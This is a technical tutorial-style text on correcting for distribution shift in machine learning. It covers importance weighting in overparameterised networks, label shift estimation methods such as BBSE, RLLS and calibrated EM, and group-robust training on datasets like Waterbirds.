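If the classifier gets every training example right, doubling θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. No finite θ minimises the loss, so training keeps enlarging the parameters. The margins grow without limit while the shift stays at 5.5, so the shift eventually becomes negligible compared with them. The examples nearest the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes.

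Suppose there are only two training examples, one of class −1 at x = 0 and one of class +1 at x = 1, and the second has weight w. The classifier's score is a(x − c), with slope a and cut-off c. For large margins, the weighted loss is close to

w e^(−a(1−c)) + e^(−ac)

For a given slope, this is lowest at

c = 1/2 − log(w)/(2a)

With w = 256, the cut-off is 0.22 at a slope of 10, 0.47 at 100 and 0.497 at 1,000. Without weights, it would be 0.5 at every slope.

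In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain this another way. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary. Removing examples can move it, which fits Byrd and Lipton's result with discarded photographs.

### The formal results and their assumptions

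Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a small constant step size. They assume an exponential loss, linearly separable data and weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

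(log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest achievable margin, and p* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin boundary. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, affect the numerator but not the limit. Weights that emphasise the examples near the boundary make the numerator smaller, so they can speed up training. The denominator contains log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

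If no straight boundary separates the classes, some margins cannot keep growing. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then permanently affect the part of the solution that the overlapping examples determine.

The result for neural networks is weaker. It assumes that the network separates the training data at some point, that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant, and that training minimises the loss plus a vanishingly small penalty on large parameters. Under these assumptions, the margin relative to the size of the parameters approaches its maximum regardless of how the training examples are weighted. But two networks with the same margin can still classify some inputs differently.

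*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to methods that change the weights during training, such as group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss. The argument starts with linear regression with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination, added to the starting parameters, fits every example. The weights can therefore change the steps training takes, but training that fits every example ends at the same parameters.

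The proof that training reaches this solution requires a small step size and weights that settle at positive values. Under further technical conditions, the result also holds approximately for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, and the difference between weighted and unweighted predictions disappears as the width grows. For classification with logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that linear models approach the maximum-margin solution. Their theorem for wide networks in classification also requires an L2 penalty, which adds to the loss a multiple of the squared size of the parameters (or of their squared distance from the starting values).

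They also show that a mild penalty barely restores the effect of weights. In wide networks with squared loss, if the penalised network's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount of order √ε. In a demonstration with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted training reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the solutions differed, but the training loss no longer fell to zero.

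The paper's title goes beyond what its theorems prove. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may not behave like extremely wide ones, and that the theory assumes long training without early stopping.

### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail with one that falls as 1/m^α for large margins. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it:

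w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α

With α = 1, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin is. In the two-example case, the best cut-off becomes 1/(1 + √w), which is 0.06 for w = 256, whether the slope is 10 or 1,000.

The usual importance weights may be too weak for this loss. Wang and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which each class forms a cluster in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. One class has τ times as many training examples as the other, but the two are equally common in the target. They prove that with α = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, the error approaches zero as the problem grows, if the cluster centres move apart fast enough. The maximum-margin classifier's error stays at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe.

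The cube arises because examples in such a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so training can set their margins almost independently. An example's margin grows as the cube root of its weight, and its influence on the classifier is proportional to that margin. If the rare class has a tenth as many examples, each needs ten times the influence, which takes a weight of 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

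Wang and colleagues then tested real networks on two tasks. In one, the training and validation data contained 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, and the test set had equal numbers of each. In the other, the networks had to recognise hair colour in a small sample of CelebA, and the test set had equal numbers from four groups. Wang and colleagues compared the polynomial loss (α = 1) with cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss extended to any number of classes. The "stronger weights" are the importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

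| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Stronger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Importance weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Stronger weights, stopped early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

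In the first three rows, the networks trained until they fitted all the training data. Weights raised accuracy with the polynomial loss but not with cross-entropy. The practical gain is smaller than this contrast suggests, because the polynomial loss is less accurate than cross-entropy without weights. The best polynomial-loss result in these rows is about 3 points above unweighted cross-entropy on each task. On the faces, stopping weighted cross-entropy early gave even higher accuracy.

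Tuning α and the strength of the weights raised the polynomial loss's score on the animals to 67.3%. Another loss, which adjusts the network's outputs separately for each class, reached 69.3%, but only after Wang and colleagues searched well beyond its published settings.

### Stopping early and limiting the parameters

Early stopping works because weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40, and the common classes from the rare ones by step 150. It began to tell the two rare classes apart only around step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all classes by step 70.

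They explain this with a simplified model in which the features of each training example are free parameters and the loss is squared error. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency reduce this factor to 1.13 for R = 10, and to no more than 1.41 for any R. The model describes learning on the training data only, so it does not predict when test accuracy will peak.

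Wang and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring importance-weighted accuracy on held-out data. The stopping point matters because the benefit of weighting can disappear as training continues. Byrd and Lipton tested weights on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a test set weighted to match, and found that the weights helped early in training, then less and less. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. Lipton, Wang and Smola had used weights for a similar correction in 2018, but trained for only 10 epochs.

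An L2 penalty preserves some of the weights' effect by stopping the parameters from growing. If it holds the slope at 10 in the two-example case, the cut-off stays at 0.22. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that an L2 penalty kept some of the effect in their networks, but they object that the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target distribution.

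Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not preserve the weights' effect. This fits the margin argument, because dropout does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network's layers, preserved some of the effect. The weights still influenced a residual network, a common type of image classifier, after 1,000 epochs, but not without batch normalisation. The reason is unclear, because the final layer's parameters still grew large.

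### Updating the weights during training

Dynamic importance weighting re-estimates the weights as the network learns. It requires a small labelled sample from the target, so it can also correct changes in P(y|x). Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of source examples and a batch of labelled target examples.
2. Calculate the network's current loss on each example.
3. Choose weights that make the distribution of the source losses resemble that of the target losses.
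4. Update the network using the weighted source examples.

The original dynamic importance weighting method, from 2020, uses kernel mean matching and fully solves an optimisation problem for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with one or a few small adjustments to the previous weights, because the network's next update makes an exact solution obsolete. This reduced training time per epoch by more than 95% on ImageNet. The faster method also works with other weight estimators, including KLIEP and least-squares importance fitting.

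To test dynamic weights on ImageNet, the researchers gave 40% of the training examples wrong labels and kept 20,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample. Accuracy was 57.7% with equal weights and 63.3% to 65.9% with dynamic weights, depending on the estimation method. Training on only those 20,000 images gave 11.6%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the KLIEP version fell by less than 1 point when the researchers cut the target sample from 1,000 images to 10.

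These gains are consistent with the margin argument. The theorems of Xu and Zhai assume that every weight stays above some positive limit, but in the CIFAR-10 test, the mislabelled examples that Fang and colleagues examined received weights close to zero, which has almost the same effect as discarding them. When the correct weights are moderate, as in most covariate shifts, they may still lose their effect on the network.

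### Fine-tuning pretrained models

A pretrained model has already learned from a large dataset, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller one for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, so the weights may still matter when training stops. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as having the same meaning took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4.

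The same weights can therefore give different classifiers after 3 epochs and after 30, so it makes sense to choose the weights and the length of training together. These epoch counts may not carry over to other set-ups, since Byrd and Lipton used no weight decay and a different optimiser from the usual one. Zhai and colleagues' theory suggests another benefit of pretraining. If long training makes the solution depend on the examples and the starting parameters but not on the weights, pretraining can still improve the solution by providing better starting parameters.

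Some practitioners retrain only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers produce. If the retraining examples outnumber the features, a linear classifier often cannot separate them, and weights then have a lasting effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated which weight gives both classes the same error in this case. For squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight on the rare class should be

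ρ = r + (r − 1) δ / (2π − δ)

where π is the share of the rare class, r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With unlimited data, δ is zero and the formula gives the usual weight. With less data, the classifier overfits the few rare examples, so they need more weight. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight makes the two errors equal.

Suppose that the rare class makes up 20% of the data, that there are five examples per feature and that each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The usual weight is 4, and the formula gives 7. Solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations for this case gives the following errors:

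| Weight on the rare class | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from using weights at all. Raising the weight from 4 to 7 barely improves performance on the rare class and worsens it on the common class.

The adjustment can be much larger when data are scarce. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, which made up 9% of the data, from trucks. Most of the network's features carried little information, so the researchers counted only the two directions that explain 99% of the variance. For 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 21 instead of the usual 10. The larger weight produced a more balanced classifier, although the results varied widely because each sample contained only one or two aeroplanes. On CelebA,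 the formula predicted that the best weight would rise as the number of examples fell, but it did not predict the exact value. With 1,000 examples, the formula's weight was close to the usual one, but neither was the best, possibly because the retraining and test data differed slightly.

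## Correcting for a changed class balance

Target shift is the easiest shift to correct because a few class proportions take the place of a whole density ratio. Under covariate shift, every possible input needs its own importance weight. Under target shift, P(x|y) is the same in the source and the target, so it cancels:

Pₜ(x,y) / Pₛ(x,y) = Pₜ(y) P(x|y) / (Pₛ(y) P(x|y)) = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y) = w(y)

Every example of a class therefore gets the same weight w(y), whether x is one test score or a photograph with a million pixels. The source labels give Pₛ(y), so with two classes the only unknown is the share of positives in the target. The support condition is also easier to meet, because it only requires every class in the target to occur in the source.

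### Adjusting the predicted probabilities

Once the weights are known, an analyst can correct a trained classifier without touching its parameters. By Bayes' rule, Pₛ(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y)Pₛ(y), and Pₜ(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y)Pₜ(y). To get from one to the other, multiply each predicted probability by its class weight and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

Pₜ(y|x) = w(y) Pₛ(y|x) / Σ w(y′) Pₛ(y′|x)

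This correction is called prior adjustment. Suppose 50% of source patients are positive but only 20% of target patients are. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives. If the classifier gives a patient a 70% chance of being positive, multiplying 0.7 and 0.3 by these weights gives 0.28 and 0.48. The corrected chance is 0.28/0.76, or 37%, so the prediction switches to "negative". The correction divides every patient's odds of being positive by four, so the classifier predicts "positive" only when the source probability is above 80%. In the example with two normal distributions, the same formula moves the threshold from 1 to 2.10.

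With two classes, prior adjustment never changes which of two patients has the higher predicted probability, so AUROC stays the same. It can still improve accuracy and calibration.

### Adjusting or retraining

The alternative is to retrain the classifier with the loss on each source example multiplied by w(y). Both methods give the same probabilities when the model is well specified and data is unlimited, but they can differ when the model is misspecified. In logistic regression, for example, the score is θ·x + b, and prior adjustment adds the constant log(w(1)/w(0)) to it, which moves the boundary without tilting it. Retraining can also change θ and so tilt the boundary, which may suit the new class balance better.

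Adjustment takes much less computation than retraining, which has to be repeated whenever the class balance changes. It also avoids the problem of weights losing their effect in large neural networks, because it changes the outputs after training. But it needs accurate probabilities, while weighted retraining needs only the weights.

Direct comparisons are scarce. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) compared several ways of estimating the weights but did not retrain any networks, citing Byrd and Lipton's results and the computation required.

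### Estimating the proportions from predicted classes

Without target labels, the obvious estimate of the share of positives is the share that the classifier predicts to be positive. This is usually wrong. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives in held-out source data, and that it flags 34% of the target. Many of those flags are false alarms. If π is the true share of positives and the two rates have not changed, then

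0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34

and π is 0.14/0.7 = 20%. From a balanced source, this gives the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 used above.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, apply this calculation to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation (BBSE). They later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. The method relies on a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that really belong to class j. If μ lists the shares of the target that the classifier puts in each class, then Cw = μ. For the flagging example with a balanced source, the two equations are

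0.45 w(1) + 0.10 w(0) = 0.34

0.05 w(1) + 0.40 w(0) = 0.66

and their solution is again 0.4 and 1.6. The full procedure is:

1. Split the labelled source data into two halves and train a classifier on one of them.
2. Calculate the confusion matrix on the other half.
3. If the matrix is too close to non-invertible, set every weight to 1 and stop. Otherwise, apply the classifier to the target and solve for the weights.
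4. Replace any negative weights with 0 and retrain the classifier with the weighted loss.

BBSE works even if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are wrong, because the confusion matrix records its mistakes. However, a poor classifier makes the estimate imprecise. With two classes, the calculation ends by dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates. With 1,000 target inputs and known rates, the standard error in the example is 0.015/0.7, or about 2 percentage points. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the standard error would be about 16 points. If it flagged both classes equally often, the matrix would have no inverse, and the target predictions would contain no information about the class balance.

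If a classifier never predicts a rare class, the matrix again has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, or merging the classes that the classifier cannot separate. Their error bound grows with the size of the weights, so they recommend collecting equal numbers of source examples from each class when the target proportions are unknown and an analyst can choose which examples to label.

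Small samples can produce extreme weights by chance. Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address this with a method called RLLS. Instead of solving Cw = μ exactly, it looks for the weights that minimise

‖Cw − μ‖ + λ‖w − 1‖

where the second term penalises weights that differ from 1, the value for no shift. The choice of λ can matter a great deal. If the weights must also be consistent with proportions that add up to 1, the two-class problem is all or nothing. In the flagging example, any λ below 0.35 leaves the estimate at 20%, while any λ above 0.35 returns it to the source's 50%. With more classes, intermediate answers are possible. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, RLLS improved accuracy over earlier methods, especially with small samples and large shifts.

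### Expectation-maximisation

Predicted classes discard information, because a patient with a 51% chance of being positive counts the same as one with a 99% chance. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimation when some of the data, here the target labels, are missing:

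1. Start by assuming that the target has the same class proportions as the source.
2. Use the current proportions to adjust the predicted probabilities for every target input.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over the target. The averages are the new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the flagging example, a flagged source input has a 0.45/0.55 = 82% chance of being positive, and an unflagged one has an 11% chance. If these are the classifier's two possible outputs, averaging them over the target gives a first estimate of the positive share, 0.34×0.82 + 0.66×0.11 = 35%. Adjusting the probabilities to this share and averaging again gives 28%, then 25%, then 23%, and the estimate settles at 20%, where the adjusted chance for a flagged input is 53%.

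The procedure searches for the weights that make the target inputs most likely, which means maximising the average of

log Σ w(y) Pₛ(y|x)

over the target, with weights that correspond to valid proportions. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the function is concave, so any maximum it reaches is the global one.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20% of the cases. The table compares EM with the confusion-matrix method when the estimates from each are used for prior adjustment.

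| Dataset | Estimated share, EM | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Accuracy before | After EM | After confusion matrix | With the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Adjusting for the estimated class share achieved most of the accuracy gain possible with the true share, even when the estimate was several points off. The adjustment helped least with breast cancer, where the networks were already over 90% accurate and few cases were close enough to the decision boundary for it to change their predicted class.

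The comparison is somewhat unfair to the confusion-matrix method because Saerens and colleagues calculated the matrix on the training data, where a classifier usually looks better than it is. The method then counts some false alarms as real positives, which may partly explain why it overestimated the rare class. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by holding out half of the source data.

When the class balance has not changed, adjusting for it can only add noise from estimation errors. In an artificial problem with an unchanged balance, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting only when a likelihood-ratio test is significant. The test statistic is twice the increase in the log-likelihood of the target inputs, and it is compared with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of classes. In the artificial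 problem, the test detected every change of 10 percentage points or more in all ten repetitions and raised no false alarms.

### What calibration contributes

EM treats the classifier's outputs as true source probabilities, so they must be calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose that the classifier in the flagging example outputs 99% for every flagged input and 1% for the rest, instead of the correct 82% and 11%. EM then makes almost no correction for false alarms, and it estimates the share of positives at 34%, the same as simple counting.

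Analysts can correct the probabilities with held-out source data. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's output scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. This makes the network less confident overall, but its probabilities may still be systematically too high for some classes. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a separate constant to each class's score. The likelihood method above is called maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS), whether EM or another algorithm finds the maximum. Its modern form uses calibrated probabilities.

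Alexandari and colleagues measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10. They drew new class proportions at random, used 8,000 held-out source images for calibration and the confusion matrices, and estimated the weights from 8,000 target images. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, in ten-thousandths, under the most severe shifts. In these tests, BBSE and RLLS used average probabilities instead of predicted classes.

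| Calibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 2.2 | 10.4 | 9.3 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of RLLS, but calibration with bias correction reduced it to about a quarter of RLLS's error. Calibration made little difference to the other two methods, which already use the confusion matrix to correct for the classifier's mistakes. Temperature scaling alone was not enough, which suggests the main problem was the bias towards certain classes.

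The ranking varied between experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RLLS was slightly more accurate than calibrated EM when the shift was mild and the sample was large. When the share of healthy eyes in a set of retinal photographs fell from 73% to 50%, EM beat both rivals even without calibration. Bias correction still improved the final predictions there. With 1,500 images for calibration, prior adjustment raised accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 2.2 points without calibration.

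Alexandari and colleagues also changed how EM calculates the source proportions. They average the classifier's predicted probabilities over held-out source data instead of counting source labels. If the classifier predicts a class too often, it does so on both source and target data, so the error partly cancels. They prove that with enough data, EM must use these averages to estimate no shift when there is none.

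*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why calibrated EM does so well. It proves that maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS), which EM computes, converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated for all classes jointly and its confusion matrix, calculated from predicted probabilities, is invertible. With a finite sample, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of target inputs. The other part is proportional to the calibration error, which more target data cannot reduce.

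Garg and colleagues also showed that a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. It replaces each prediction with the average outcome for everyone in the same predicted class. In the flagging example, the only possible outputs were 82% and 11%. When they gave MLLS these crude probabilities, it performed about as well as BBSE. With finer probabilities, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the finer probabilities rather than from maximising a likelihood. Finer calibration needs enough held-out source data to avoid overfitting.

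*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents an alternative designed to work with weaker calibration. The method first counts the predicted classes of the inputs about which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, adjusts each prediction to the proportions counted so far, and adds its most likely class to the count. Finally, it adjusts all the predictions and counts them again. Because the method counts only the most likely class, that class needs to be right after adjustment, but its exact probability matters less. The method consistently beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with several kinds of calibration.

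Classifiers make few mistakes on those two datasets, and counting the most likely class works best when classes hardly overlap. In the flagging example, even after perfect adjustment, every flagged input has a 53% chance of being positive. Counting the most likely class would therefore put the share of positives at 34%, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct 20%.

### When P(x|y) also changes

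All of these estimators assume that the classifier's error rates within each class are the same in the source and the target. Suppose that 20% of the target is positive and the true-positive rate is still 90%, but the false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 30%, perhaps because of a new scanner. The classifier now flags 0.9×0.2 + 0.3×0.8 = 42% of the target. With the old rates, the estimated share of positives is (0.42 − 0.20)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 31%.

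Prior adjustment then gives a flagged patient a 67% chance of being positive. The true chance is 0.18/0.42, or 43%. The adjusted figure is closer to the truth than the original 82%, but it still leads to the wrong prediction.

Adjustment can also make a correct classifier wrong. Suppose the flagged share falls from 55% in the balanced source to 34% in the target because of a covariate shift. Flagged inputs still have an 82% chance of being positive and the others an 11% chance, so the original probabilities need no correction, and averaging them gives the true share of positives, 35%. BBSE and EM would both estimate 20%, and prior adjustment would lower the probability for a flagged input from 82% to 53%.

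González and colleagues tested six estimators of class proportions under several types of shift. Those that worked well under target shift did not necessarily work well under the other types, and none was reliable under all of them.

Unlabelled data can reveal some of these failures. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated w(y) and comparing their features with those of the target examples. If P(x|y) has stayed the same, the two should differ only by sampling error. This check needs detailed features. If the only feature is the predicted class, and there are two classes, any flagged share between 20% and 90% fits some class balance exactly, so the comparison would detect neither the new scanner nor the covariate shift. An estimated share of positives below 0% or above 100% is a clearer warning. If the classifier flagged 15% of a large target sample, for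 example, the estimate would be −7%.

### RLSbench

In practice, P(y) and P(x|y) often change together. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. In most pairs, P(x|y) changed, for example because the target came from a new hospital or a later year. In the rest, the target was a held-out part of the source data, so P(x|y) stayed the same. Changes in the target class proportions ranged from none to severe.

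Many of the methods train a network to produce features whose distribution is the same in the source and the target, which causes errors when the class balance changes. If half of the source is positive, a network that is perfect on the source predicts "positive" for half of it, and identical feature distributions make it predict "positive" for half of the target too. If only 20% of the target is positive, the network misclassifies at least 30% of it. Luo and Ren (2022), in *Generalized Label Shift Correction via Minimum Uncertainty Principle*, describe this problem and propose matching the features within each class instead, under an assumption called generalised label shift.

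Garg and colleagues found that methods other than feature matching have the same problem. The adaptation methods often beat an unadapted classifier when the class proportions hardly changed, but nearly all of them did worse than it under the most severe changes. The exception was Noisy Student, which repeatedly trains a new network on the previous network's predictions.

The researchers then added two simple corrections to the existing methods:

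1. Resampling: during training, draw equal numbers of source examples from each class, and do the same for the target using the network's current predictions as labels.
2. Reweighting: after training, estimate the target proportions with RLLS and apply prior adjustment.

The corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed greatly, but affected it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of severity, including no change, so the gains look smaller there. CDANN matches features together with predicted classes, and FixMatch trains on its own confident predictions for target images.

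| Data | Unadapted | Unadapted, reweighted | CDANN | CDANN, both corrections | FixMatch | FixMatch, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Tissue slides | 77.0% | 77.9% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Satellite images | 69.0% | 70.3% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
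| Online comments | 86.8% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Income | 77.4% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 80.4% | – | – |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.9% | – | – |

On the comments and the income data, prior adjustment of the unadapted classifier did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. On images, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. It improved accuracy on the satellite images but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% on DomainNet, where the classifier learns from photographs and must also recognise paintings, sketches and clip art. Such a large change in P(x|y) probably makes the estimated class proportions inaccurate. Adaptation can help, because a classifier that is more accurate on the new images also gives better estimates. On the images and tables, RLLS was generally more accurate with adapted classifiers than with unadapted ones.

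The results on satellite images are a reason not to apply the corrections automatically. CDANN was already 8 points less accurate than a classifier with no adaptation, and the two corrections together lowered its accuracy by another 6. Resampling caused the drop, since reweighting alone raised CDANN's accuracy from 60.8% to 61.9%. Resampling uses the network's predictions to balance the target, so it may fail when many of those predictions are wrong.

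Garg and colleagues also tested methods designed for changes in class proportions. One, IW-CDANN, estimates the class weights after every epoch and uses them in CDANN's training loss. Its average accuracy on images was 71.5%, barely above plain CDANN and below the 72.3% CDANN reached with the two corrections. In theory, both approaches make the same correction given unlimited data. Garg and colleagues suggest the approaches may differ in practice because weights in the training loss have little effect on overparameterised networks, while resampling can still work.

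## Keeping accuracy up for groups whose shares change

When the groups are the classes, prior adjustment can use new shares estimated from unlabelled target data. For other groups, such as men and women, the new shares are often unknown during training, and the classifier may later be used on several different mixes. The usual goal is a classifier that does reasonably well on all of these mixes.

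### Why the worst group matters

As before, the source and the target are mixtures of the same groups, with shares α(g) and β(g). If an analyst knew β, giving each example the weight β(g)/α(g) would correct the mix. Otherwise, let R_g(h) be the risk of classifier h within group g. The target risk is

Rₜ(h) = Σ β(g) R_g(h)

The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so this is an average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the target consists entirely of the worst group. Therefore

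max over β of Σ β(g) R_g(h) = max over g of R_g(h)

Guarding against every possible mixture means choosing the classifier whose worst group has the lowest risk.

In the earlier example, a classifier with accuracies of 97% and 50% on two groups fell from 94.7% to 73.5% overall when the groups became equally common. A classifier with accuracies of 93% and 85% scores 92.6% on the source, so ERM would not select it. But it scores 89% on the equal mix and at least 85% on any mix.

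This protection lowers accuracy when the shares barely change, as the source scores show. The objective can also be unhelpful if one group's labels are pure noise. Every rule is wrong on half of that group, so the worst-group risk is the same whether a rule's error rate on everyone else is 5% or 45%.

### How a classifier learns the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

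| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background is right for 4,555 of these images (95%) and wrong for the other 240. A large network can learn this rule early and then memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training to train a network that classified every training image correctly. It was 97.3% accurate on new images with the same mix of groups, but 60.0% accurate on new images from its worst group.

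In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reproduced this behaviour in a linear classifier. Each artificial input had a small feature that was enough to identify the class, a larger feature that usually agreed with the class, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The classifier used the larger feature for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Using the small feature as well would have done little to improve its fit to the training data, although that feature alone would have classified almost everything correctly.

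### Four finer types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues treat an input as a combination of core features, which indicate the label, and attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y,core) / P(a|core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same. The other two can change in four basic ways, which often occur together:

| Type | Training data | Test data | Example |
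|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | an attribute goes with one label | the attribute is unrelated to the label | backgrounds in Waterbirds |
| Attribute imbalance | some attribute values are rare | all values are equally common | sentences with and without words like "never" |
| Class imbalance | some classes are rare | all classes are equally common | blond hair, 15% of CelebA |
| Unseen attributes | some attribute values are missing | those values occur | objects in new surroundings |

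Attribute imbalance does not have to affect the ideal classifier. If an attribute value is equally rare in every class, the middle factor of the formula is 1. A trained classifier then does worse because it has too few examples to learn how the classes look when that value is present.

Unseen attributes correspond to domain generalisation in WILDS. Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples.

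### Balancing the groups

The simplest remedy is to make the groups count equally in training. Group reweighting divides the loss on each example by the size of its group, or draws examples from all groups equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and removes 95% of the data. After either correction, the background no longer predicts whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird.

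Both methods need group labels for the training data. Without them, an analyst can balance the classes, but this may not remove the shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the background still predicts the type of bird about 95% of the time after the classes are balanced.

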